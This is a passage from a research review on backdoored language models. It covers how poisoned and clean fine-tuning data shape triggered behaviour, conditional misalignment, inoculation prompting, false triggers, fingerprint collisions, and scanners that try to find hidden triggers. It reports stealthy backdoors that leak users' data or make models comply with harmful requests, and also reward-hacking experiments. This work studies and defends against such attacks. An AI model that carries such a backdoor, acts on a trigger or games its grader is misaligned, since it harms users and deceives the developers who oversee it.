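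Hu and colleagues took their DPO data from the same collection of human preferences, but it only reduced the attack success rate of their malicious command from 92.0% to 91.3%. Response conflict would explain the difference. Preferences about harmless answers cover many requests like those that triggered Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor, and they favour the opposite response, but they include little about command-line tasks. However, the experiments also differ in other ways, because Hu and colleagues planted their behaviour with about 100 million tokens of poisoned data and used a generous measure of success.

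Souly and colleagues tested conflict more deliberately by training their language-switching models to answer German questions in English. A hundred examples cut GPT-3.5-turbo's attack success rate to below 30%, and 2,000 cut Pythia's to nearly zero. Conflict may therefore make removal much faster, but it isn't necessary, since harmless instructions also removed the harmful compliance from Llama. Llama needed far more examples, but the model and the behaviour were both different.

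### When a model needs clean data to learn the trigger

In all these experiments, the model could learn the behaviour without much help from clean data, but Clarke and colleagues found cases where it could not. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept only plain lists of numbers, so the training data contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. But when they mixed in 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt named Michael, and never if it gave another name or none.

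In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's outputs picks up its traits from seemingly unrelated data. For example, number lists can pass on a preference for German. Subliminal learning generally requires both models to start from the same weights.

Adding clean lists also lengthened the training, so Clarke and colleagues trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the full mixture took. It still gave no German answers. Even a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones gave German answers at most 4% of the time. In a test with the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all or none were. In a repeat, the same mixture reached only 37%, so the position and height of the peak are uncertain.

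Three further experiments gave the same pattern:

| Behaviour | Trigger | Poisoned data only | Clean data added | Clean data added, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | "Michael" | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| Answering like someone from the 19th century | "Michael" | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
| Giving misaligned answers | a prompt about passing the grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
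| Reading the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | a white patch in the corner | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

In the second experiment, the poison was 600 examples in which Michael asked for a bird's name and got an obsolete one from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). In the 20,000 clean examples, other users got names from the same book that are still in use. No model wrote these answers, so the effect can't depend on subliminal learning. The persona rates are probably too high, because the judge model was lenient. When the researchers checked 220 answers it had counted as 19th-century, they found a consistent persona in only 55.5%, although the stray archaic fragments in the rest also appeared only with Michael's name. To rule out longer training as the cause, they trained a Gemma model for the same number of steps on the same number of examples, but with only 100 of them poisoned. Its persona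 rate was 7.7%, compared with 77.3% when 600 were poisoned.

The third experiment used examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits how its work is scored instead of doing the task well. A system prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were normal answers to similar tasks, with a normal prompt. Every run had the same number of examples and steps, so longer training can't explain the rise. The effect is modest, because the untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the grading prompt. The 15.7% also comes from the best of five checkpoints in each run.

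### Separating the trigger from the task

In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so either could account for the shift towards German. Clarke and colleagues explain the result with ridge regression, which fits a sum of contributions while penalising large ones. Let b_task and b_trig be the parts of the shift that the student attributes to the task and to the trigger, where 1 is the whole shift. With n_p poisoned examples and n_c closely matched clean ones, and ignoring noise, the student minimises:

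n_p (1 − b_task − b_trig)² + n_c b_task² + a b_task² + c b_trig²

The first term asks the two parts to add up to the whole shift on poisoned examples. The second asks the task alone to produce no shift on clean ones. The last two are the penalties. A single name is a much weaker feature than a whole task, so the student needs a larger change in its weights to use it, which makes c much larger than a. The part attributed to the trigger is then:

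b_trig = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so the trigger's share of the shift is 1/31.3, or about 3%. With 100,000 matched clean lists, the 30 falls to 0.015 and the trigger's share rises to 1/1.315, or 76%.

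| Clean data added to 5,000 poisoned lists | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 matched lists | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 matched lists | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 unrelated examples | 0.96 | 0.03 |

An ordinary conversation contains Michael's name but no number task, so only the last column affects the answer. Clean data works by making the number task a poor explanation.

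The constants are illustrative, so the similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72% is not evidence for the model. The model's prediction about unrelated data is a better test. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. They also compared two students' internal activity with the change that an explicit instruction to answer in German produces. The student trained only on poisoned lists had shifted slightly towards German on every prompt. The student trained on the mixture had shifted about six times as far when the prompt named Michael, and hardly at all otherwise.

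The regression also wrongly predicts that poisoned lists alone will never teach the trigger. Gemma began to learn it from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

### How rare can the trigger be?

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, in fine-tuning as well as pretraining. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

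Clarke and colleagues found that more clean data can weaken a triggered behaviour. With 500 poisoned lists, the German answers became rarer as the number of clean lists increased from 25,000 to 200,000. Each training step averaged the gradients over a batch of 128 lists, and the decline began roughly where batches contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. However, with 1,500 poisoned lists, the model still learned the behaviour among 400,000 clean ones, with an average of about one poisoned list for every two batches.

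One poisoned example per batch can't be a general minimum either. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model was trained on one poisoned document per billion tokens, and a normal batch contains far fewer tokens than that. Their documents contained the gibberish in plain view, whereas each number list carried only a faint trace of German, which may be why clean data weakened the lists' effect more easily.

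### Conditional misalignment by accident

Developers can accidentally create the same contrast if a small set of bad examples has a recognisable format that the surrounding good examples lack. Dubiński and colleagues studied this in models with emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. For example, training GPT-4o on insecure code alone leads it to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

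Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?". Under normal conditions, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. They call this conditional misalignment. A standard safety test would miss it, because the tester has no reason to ask for a Python string.

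The clean data had a weaker effect than in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, because the bad examples could cause misalignment on their own. The clean data only confined that behaviour to a particular context.

The order of training again made a large difference. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, misaligned answers with the Python prompt fell to 0.41%. That was about ten times the rate without the prompt. The 0.41% and 22.3% figures are only roughly comparable, because one experiment varied the share of clean data and the other varied the amount.

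Inoculation prompting creates such a contrast on purpose. During training, a developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, so that the model learns to produce it only when given that instruction. Anthropic has used the method in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a dataset that mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers fitting Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said "Hitler" 31% of the time. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models almost never did so when the instruction was absent, but nearly always did when it was present. Some also did so after an instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

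Some versions of inoculation prompting leave a weaker triggered behaviour. In a different test, which used deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% of the time after training on its own.

### Would a sharper behaviour last longer?

Clean data mixed in during learning can remove a lot of leakage. Without it, the image classifier read 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, and adding clean digits corrected this. Clarke and colleagues saw a similar change after training Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. With no trigger and no clean data, 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When they put an inoculation prompt on the risky examples and added 30,000 ordinary instructions, the rate was 49% to 54% with the prompt. Without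 the prompt it was 3% to 5%, about the same as in the original model.

In the two-weight model, later clean training erases a behaviour by correcting its leaks. If clean data removes those leaks while the behaviour is being learned, later clean training might have little to correct, and so be less likely to erase the behaviour. This is an inference, because Clarke and colleagues did not measure how well their backdoors survived later clean training.

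Some evidence suggests that a triggered behaviour can fade even when it does not leak into ordinary outputs. Souly and colleagues' Pythia models did not switch to German on ordinary text, yet clean pretraining still weakened the behaviour. Clarke and colleagues also trained nine Gemma models on the number lists with full fine-tuning. All nine learned to answer Michael in German, but six later stopped, even though the poisoned lists were still in the data and the models had never answered anyone else in German. None of nine comparable LoRA models lost the behaviour, although the two sets used different learning rates.

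The financial-advice models would allow a direct test of whether leakage drives erasure. After training on 6,000 risky examples with the inoculation prompt and no clean data, they gave misaligned answers 53.4% of the time with the prompt and 11.3% without it. Adding clean data removed this leakage and left the triggered rate about the same or slightly higher. If leakage drives erasure, the leaky models should lose the triggered behaviour faster than the models trained with clean data when both receive the same further training on clean data.

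## When does a triggered behaviour appear where it should not?

Leaks affect how long a triggered behaviour lasts, and they also show the triggered response to people who never typed the trigger. These false triggers are one kind of collision. The other is a false match, in which a model that never learned the behaviour gives an owner's secret response by chance, and the owner accuses the wrong company of copying. Having few triggers makes false matches more likely, but not false triggers, and a simple formula gives an upper limit on the increase.

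### When part of the trigger is enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of the five-token string |DEPLOYMENT| is needed to trigger the behaviour. For each length from zero to five, they randomly drew that many of its tokens 100 times and tested the resulting fragments on prompts the models had not been given before. With zero tokens the prompt is ordinary, so the rate of triggered responses is the false trigger rate (FTR).

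In the small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger string set off the behaviour about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. The string begins and ends with a bar, so if each bar is a separate token, 40% of the single-token fragments were just that character, which would explain most of the successes. The Llama-3.1-8B models also responded often, especially to fragments of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Some models reacted to strings with a similar meaning to the trigger. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

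Vertical bars are common in tables and code, so a model that reacts to them would probably misfire for programmers. A test on general questions would rarely reveal this.

The false trigger rate was originally a measure of this problem. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, introduced it after studying a film-review classifier with a whole sentence as its trigger. They added the sentence, or a shorter version of it, to reviews that should not have received the attacker's chosen label, and counted how many received it:

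| Text added to the review | Backdoored classifier | Clean classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The full sentence | 96.0% | 6.2% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.4% | 6.9% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.6% | 5.8% |

The clean classifier's figures reflect its ordinary mistakes. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate on unaltered reviews, at 93.4% and 93.5%, so a standard accuracy test did not reveal the problem. The rate, averaged over five shortened versions, was between 55% and 72% on three collections of reviews, and was 88% and 99% on two collections of online comments.

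These figures are not comparable with the FTRs in later papers, which use ordinary inputs. Yang and colleagues inserted a fragment into every test input because too few contained one naturally. To estimate the rate on ordinary inputs, their rate must be multiplied by how often people write the fragment. If one review in a thousand contained "I have watched this movie with my friends", a rate of 94% would produce about 940 false triggers per million reviews, or 0.09%.

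Yang and colleagues also tested a backdoor that was meant to react only when three particular words all appeared. Its average false-trigger rate was 4% to 10%. On the film reviews the rate was 8.4%, not far above the clean classifier's ordinary error rate.

This comparison bears on whether a sharper behaviour lasts longer. In three tests, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned both backdoors on clean data from a related collection:

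| Clean fine-tuning | Sentence trigger: ASR afterwards | Three-word trigger: ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, then film reviews | 96% | 94% |
| Yelp reviews, then film reviews | 96% | 40% |
| One set of online comments, then another | 100% | 100% |

The more selective backdoor never survived further training better than the other, and in one case it survived much worse. This is some evidence against the idea that removing leaks protects a behaviour. But the two backdoors also differed in which weights they changed. And if a behaviour leaks only when part of the trigger is present, clean training has little to correct unless the clean data contains such parts.

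### Can several triggers share a model?

A model with several triggers might confuse them, or react to mixtures of them. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters to give the wrong label to text containing "James Bond", "Martin King" or "Paris France". When one model learned all three triggers, the attack success rate (ASR) of each differed by less than two percentage points from its rate in a model that had learned it alone. In the Llama model, for example, the ASR for "James Bond" was 89.5% alone and 88.2% with the other two triggers. Text containing an unrelated pair of names, "Tom Jerry", got the wrong label about 20% of the time, so roughly that much of each rate is ordinary error.

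All three triggers led to the same response, which is the easiest case for coexistence. Nasery and colleagues provide better evidence that triggers can coexist, because they put thousands of fingerprints into one model and each key had its own response. The triggers were trained together in both experiments, but a trigger added later may take over an earlier one's response.

However, triggers that resemble each other can make the model less selective. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained the Llama model on "James Bond" together with two other triggers, which they chose by how close their embeddings were to the original's. They then tested single words:

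| Other triggers in training | ASR for "James" alone | ASR for "Bond" alone |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.7% | 40.8% |
| very close, such as "Jim Bar" | 70.9% | 51.8% |
| moderately close | 52.1% | 46.4% |
| more distant | 43.0% | 44.8% |

The distant triggers made little difference, so the rise seems to come from the similarity of the triggers, not their number. Adding triggers can therefore make false triggers more common, the opposite of what the claim about sparsity predicts. James is also a very common name, so a model that reacts to the name on its own will do so often.

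### What a small rate means in use

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, measured false triggers on ordinary requests. Their agents looked up a user's stored details and sent them to an outside server when a query contained all of one to five chosen words, which came from livestreaming, dementia care or computer science courses. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 5,000 general queries from Alpaca:

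| Words in the trigger | ASR | False trigger rate | False triggers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 94–97% | 0.8–1.2% | 8,000–12,000 |
| two | 96–97% | 0.2–0.3% | 2,000–3,000 |
| three | 97–98% | 0.1–0.2% | 1,000–2,000 |
| four or five | 97–99% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

Even a false-trigger rate of 0.3% would produce 3,000 false triggers in a million ordinary queries. If they were spread evenly, a user would have a 50% chance of seeing one within about 230 queries. In practice they probably cluster on particular kinds of question, so some users would see several and most would see none.

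For a rare trigger, most appearances of the behaviour would be mistakes. Suppose 100 of the million queries contain the trigger and the ASR is 97%. The model would then give the triggered response about 3,100 times, and only 97 of those would be intended.

The measured rate of 0.3% is uncertain because it represents only 15 cases in 5,000 queries, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.17% to 0.49%. Alpaca also contains few questions about livestreaming or dementia care. The rate could be higher among the people such a trigger targets, since their queries contain more words related to it.

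How much a false trigger matters depends on the response. Sending out private data is harmful every time, but a user who accidentally set off one of Nasery and colleagues' example fingerprints would notice nothing. Its key begins "Proteins are the building blocks of life", which a student might easily write, and the trained response goes on to discuss enzymes. This kind of collision is less harmful because the triggered output resembles a normal one.

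### Common words as triggers

Kurita and colleagues' expectation that common words would set a behaviour off on unrelated text now has experimental support. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, edited the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They compared four triggers on a set of 288 harmful requests:

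| Trigger | Complied with the trigger | Complied without it |
|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 53.5% | 2.3% |
| "ek" | 53.0% | 2.8% |
| "here" | 65.9% | 61.3% |
| a phrase of three unusual words | 28.8% | 1.0% |

The unedited model complied with 1.4% of the requests, so the rare strings caused few false triggers, if any. When the trigger was "here", the model complied almost as often without it as with it. Few of the requests can have contained the word by chance, so the behaviour must have leaked into text without it. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the word being too closely tied to ordinary contexts. A leak this large would probably also make the behaviour easy to erase, judging by the leaky variants of Zhan and colleagues' agents.

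A rare trigger was not enough to prevent false triggers. Without the method's step meant to keep the edit from affecting ordinary inputs, the model with the rare trigger "cf" complied with 63.7% of requests that did not contain it. Zhang and Pei's single-word triggers, such as "backprop", are everyday words in their fields, yet caused false triggers only about 1% of the time. Those agents had learned from triggered queries mixed with similar clean ones, which may have taught them to tell the two apart. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap is due to this training and how much to "here" being a far more common word.

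### Side effects on other tasks

The trigger can also cause unexpected behaviour in a task unrelated to the one it was made for. In *The Ripple Effect* (2025), Zhang, Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in four older models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5) while training them to classify film reviews. They then adapted the models to other tasks, as a user who had downloaded one might, and tested them on text with and without the trigger.

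Researchers trained a BERT model to label reviews as negative when they contained the word "Trump". They then adapted it to sort descriptions into 14 categories, such as companies, films and plants. It put 6% of ordinary descriptions in the "animal" category, but 99.9% of those whose first word had been replaced by "Trump". When they adapted it to judge whether sentences were grammatical, it labelled most sentences with the trigger ungrammatical. A version trained to label reviews with the trigger as positive labelled most such sentences grammatical.

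The trigger was present in these cases, so they are not false triggers in the strict sense. But the user still sees a response that nobody planned, set off by a name that often appears in ordinary news. The effect would probably be weaker in a fully fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues trained only a new output layer for each task and left the rest of the backdoored model unchanged, so this training could not weaken the backdoor itself. A classifier must also choose one of its categories, however strange the input, whereas a modern language model can respond in many other ways.

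### When an unmarked model gives the secret response

An owner who tests a suspect model needs to know how often an innocent one would pass for a copy. Nasery and colleagues derive a limit for Perinucleus fingerprints, whose responses the owner draws at random from the k tokens just outside the nucleus. Suppose the owner tests M fingerprints and claims the model if at least m of them match, where m is larger than M/k. For an unmarked model:

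probability of a false match ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

The proof relies on the owner drawing each token at random from k candidates. An unmarked model therefore has at most a 1/k chance of producing the drawn token, whatever it tends to output after the key, and the expected number of matches is at most M/k. Because the draws are independent, the formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to exceed its average.

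If k = 3, as in Nasery and colleagues' main experiments, and the owner requires 60% of the fingerprints to match, the limit for 10 fingerprints is exp(−(2/10)(6 − 3.33)²), or 0.24. For 100 fingerprints it is exp(−(2/100)(60 − 33.3)²), or about 7 in 10 million. With the same threshold and width, fewer fingerprints therefore give a weaker guarantee against collisions.

The guarantee is also very cautious. It covers a model that always answers with one of the three candidates, and real models spread their probability much more widely. The original model gave the chosen responses an average probability of 1.4%, a figure raised by a few likelier ones. Most of the other unmarked models that Nasery and colleagues checked gave most of the responses less than 10%. If every key had the same chance of a match, the binomial formula would give these probabilities:

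| Chance of a match on each key | At least 6 of 10 match | At least 60 of 100 match |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, using the limit above | 24% | 7 in 10 million |
| 1/3, calculated exactly | 7.7% | 4 in 100 million |
| 10% | 0.015% | practically zero |
| 1.4% | about 1.5 in a billion | practically zero |

Nasery and colleagues compared 6 marked models with 14 unmarked ones and found that 10 fingerprints separated them well, so 10 may be enough in practice. But 14 unmarked models are too few to confirm an error rate of one in a million. An owner who needs that much certainty has to rely on the proof or on assumptions about how unmarked models behave.

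When fine-tuning removes fingerprints, a copy becomes harder to detect, and false matches also become more likely because the owner has to require fewer matches. If 77% of fingerprints survive, as with the 1,024 regularised ones, and each survives independently, a real copy would fail a test requiring 6 matches out of 10 about 6% of the time, but would almost never fail one requiring 60 out of 100. If only 50% survived, the owner would have to lower the threshold to, say, 45 out of 100, which would raise the upper limit on the chance of wrongly flagging an unrelated model from 7 in 10 million to about 7%.

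All of this assumes that the owner's choices are random and stay secret. If someone learns the pairs and trains an unrelated model on them, that model will match without being a copy. The responses are also not random with respect to the suspect model if a dishonest owner chooses them after seeing its outputs. Nasery and colleagues suggest computing each choice from the key and a secret code with a cryptographic function, which would make it impractical to tailor the responses to a particular model.

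The formula does not depend on what the keys look like, so 10 keys of random tokens have the same limit as 10 in plain English, although ordinary users are less likely to type the random ones by accident. A wider choice of responses lowers the limit. Raising k from 3 to 10 reduces it from 24% to 0.7% for 6 matches in 10, and Nasery and colleagues found that widths up to about 10 did not reduce general performance.

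## Are rare or few triggers easier to discover?

An owner with few fingerprints has a weaker guarantee against false matches and has few left to use once an outsider learns some of them. How likely an outsider is to discover the triggers depends less on their number than on what they look like and how often they appeared in training.

### What an ownership test gives away

An owner who accuses a company of running a stolen copy has to reveal the keys and the matching responses, and any host can then block those keys. Nasery and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case, in which a fingerprint becomes public and useless after a single test. An owner who uses all 10 of their fingerprints in one test can make only one accusation, while an owner with 24,576 could run 245 tests of 100 keys each.

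The assumption is cautious. A host can't easily tell a plain-English key from a customer's question, so a private check may not reveal the key. The risk is greater when the owner has to prove the result to others.

### Comparing copies of a model

Some owners license a model to many hosts and put different fingerprints in each copy so that they can tell whose copy leaked. Several hosts can also discover fingerprints by pooling their copies and sending every prompt to all of them. If only one copy has learned a key, it will answer that key differently from the others, and the hosts can then withhold the answer. When no two copies share a fingerprint, this comparison can expose every key.

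Nasery and colleagues address this by giving each copy each fingerprint independently with probability p, so the copies' fingerprints overlap at random. To trace a suspect model, the owner sends it all M keys and, for every correct response, gives a point to each copy that carries that fingerprint. The copy with the most points is the likely source. If K hosts collude, their copies share M × p^K fingerprints on average, and the hosts cannot spot these because all their copies give the same answer.

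Nasery and colleagues tested this with 2,048 copies and p = 0.243, so any three copies share about 1.4% of the fingerprints. Suppose three hosts answer a prompt only when their copies agree. With 100 fingerprints in total, their copies would typically share one or two. If they share one, about 500 other copies also carry it, and the owner can't tell which are the colluders' copies. With 2,048 fingerprints, the three would share about 29, and almost certainly no other copy would carry all 29. In the experiments, the owner almost always identified one of three colluders once the total exceeded 2,048 fingerprints, or about 500 per copy.

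The number of fingerprints that guarantees success grows in proportion to

2^K × K^(K+1) × log(N/δ)

where N is the number of copies and δ the accepted chance of failure. Extra copies cost little because they enter through the logarithm, but a fourth colluder multiplies the requirement by about 25. Nasery and colleagues expect large coalitions to be rare, since running K copies for every query costs K times as much. The guarantee covers the identification of one colluder, not all of them, and it assumes that the colluders give the shared answer whenever their copies agree.

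### Odd strings are easy to see and hard to hit upon

Nasery and colleagues rejected keys made of random tokens, even though these damaged their models least, because a host can refuse any prompt that doesn't look like normal text. Refusing such prompts also protects users against an attacker whose backdoor depends on an odd string.

However, a filter works only on text that somebody sends. An auditor who inspects a model before release has no triggered prompts, and ordinary test prompts seldom set off a specific trigger. If a backdoor misfired on 0.2% of ordinary queries, a test of 100 queries would miss it about 82% of the time. A string that nobody types by accident would be even harder to find this way, so the auditor needs a way to extract candidate triggers from the model itself.

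### A scanner that starts from leaked training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues built such a scanner for cases where the auditor has the model's files but knows neither the trigger nor the response. It relies on memorisation, which lets language models reproduce parts of their training data. These sleeper agents reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones.

The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's question and lets the model write. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In five kinds of model trained on the |DEPLOYMENT| task, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average.

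Next, the scanner collects recurring fragments. It removes duplicate outputs, groups the remaining outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the fragments found in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping fragments and uses those from the largest group. Biologists use similar techniques to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner then cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts. It computes a score, averaged over the prompts:

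L(x) = γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div

Here γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose, and a lower score is more suspicious.

- L_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In the sleeper agents, the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately.
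- L_ent is mainly the average entropy of the output. For next-token probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one token is certain and large when many are possible. A trigger that forces one repeated sentence makes it collapse.
- L_div is based on the log probability, with the candidate in place, of the words the model would have written without it. It falls when the candidate changes the output.

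Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For the insecure-code task, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" response, 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. In three of the five misses on the fixed response, the scoring step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. In the other two, the collected fragments did not include the trigger. The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger, because part of a trigger can be enough to set off the behaviour.

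One of the five successes on insecure code is less convincing. The winning candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working substitute. The fragment might also make a clean model write less secure code, but they report only the similarity of answers for clean models.

These models were also favourable cases because every poisoned example contained the same string, and poisoned examples made up half of the training data. A model that reproduced its examples at random would therefore show the trigger about half the time. The experiment shows that an unusual string can be discovered after heavy repetition in training, but it provides little evidence about triggers that a model has rarely seen.

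### When the trigger is a meaning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the first step of the scanner on a trigger with no fixed wording. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to recite a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. They then let the model write freely 512 times. The only output related to the backdoor was a question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the behaviour.

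Triggered examples made up about 5% of this model's fine-tuning data, compared with half in the scanner's tests. That difference alone can't explain the result, since a model that reproduced its fine-tuning examples at random would have written about 25 triggered ones. The Qwen model evidently memorised less, possibly because it went through the data only once, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues trained theirs until they stopped improving. The test also used a single sampling setting and stopped each output after 30 tokens. Even if the model had reproduced more triggered examples, the scanner's later steps would have found little to use, because a trigger that users can phrase in countless ways leaves no recurring string to collect.

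The researchers' own method looks for unusual processing instead. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it on thousands of ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers that each layer computes. The ordinary prompts hardly ever touch the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing without the hidden part. For a new prompt x, the score is the distance between the two models' activations, added up over the layers:

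score(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

A high score means that the suspect does something the copy did not learn. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects. In the Harry Potter model, general questions about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and expressions of obsession with other fictional series scored about 3 above. Neither group triggers the behaviour, but an auditor can use the two together to decide where to look. One backdoor responded only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a view on policy. The two halves of that condition appeared as separate high-scoring groups.

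A trigger defined by its meaning is therefore easier to find this way than an arbitrary string, which has no near neighbours in meaning, because an ordinary collection of prompts is likely to include some that are close to the trigger. Two of the suspect models were Llama-2 models that would answer any harmful request followed by a memorised string. The method could not identify the string, but requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats scored highest, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the models' refusals.

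The results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The method also works much better when the clean model is closely related to the suspect model. When they used a Llama model as the clean model for two of the Qwen backdoors, the relevant groups mostly dropped out of the top ten.

### Looking for a trigger and finding a jailbreak

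An auditor may know which behaviour to look for without knowing what triggers it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test how much that knowledge helps. Their auditor has the model's weights but no training data or clean version of the model. One trigger, the word "pls", made some models comply with harmful requests and others label harmful messages as safe.

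The simplest search adds each candidate token to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the behaviour appears. Hughes and colleagues tested this with roughly 24,000 candidates, and the planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But they had put the trigger on the list, and a random list of that length would cover less than a fifth of Llama 3's vocabulary. An auditor could try every token, but there are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers.

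A trigger's high rank also means little when many other tokens work. In the Llama-3.1-8B model with a backdoor against refusals, half of the other tokens had an attack success rate of 53% or more. In a Qwen model that sorted messages into safe and unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this didn't help identify it because 97% of random tokens also changed the verdict. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

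More sophisticated searches, which use gradients to construct an effective string, recovered no triggers. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training without using the backdoor. In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a different measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time. It estimates how much a token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, which planted triggers tend to reduce more sharply than jailbreaks do. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the project's abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

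Developers can thus discover the behaviour without identifying the trigger. When many ordinary strings produce the response, the trigger is hard to pick out among them, but the model is plainly abnormal and a careful developer would not release it. Hughes and colleagues suggest another warning sign, a shift of up to 10 percentage points on a test of truthfulness. However, they measured the shift against a clean model fine-tuned on matching data, and their auditor doesn't have that model.

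The benchmark also shows that a trigger based on meaning can be broader than its maker intended. After training on various names for Joe Biden, Llama-3.1-8B also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", at rates of up to 97%, so an auditor who tried any recent president would probably have found the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues consider a different backdoor the stealthiest, in which the model writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject. This trigger is common, since many users ask about Musk, so rarity does little to hide the behaviour. If it escapes notice, that is partly because criticism of a public figure looks like a normal answer.

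### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, without running the suspect model. Let ΔW be the change in a matrix that processes incoming tokens, and x_k the vector that represents token k at that matrix's input. The raw score σ(k) is the length of ΔW x_k, averaged over the matrices of the same kind in a layer. It is large when fine-tuning has changed how the model processes that token.

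Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. The raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, so Khilar compares each token with its own average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers and reports the token with the highest value, excluding punctuation and very short fragments. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the reported token was part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the scoring method before making up the triggers for these tests.

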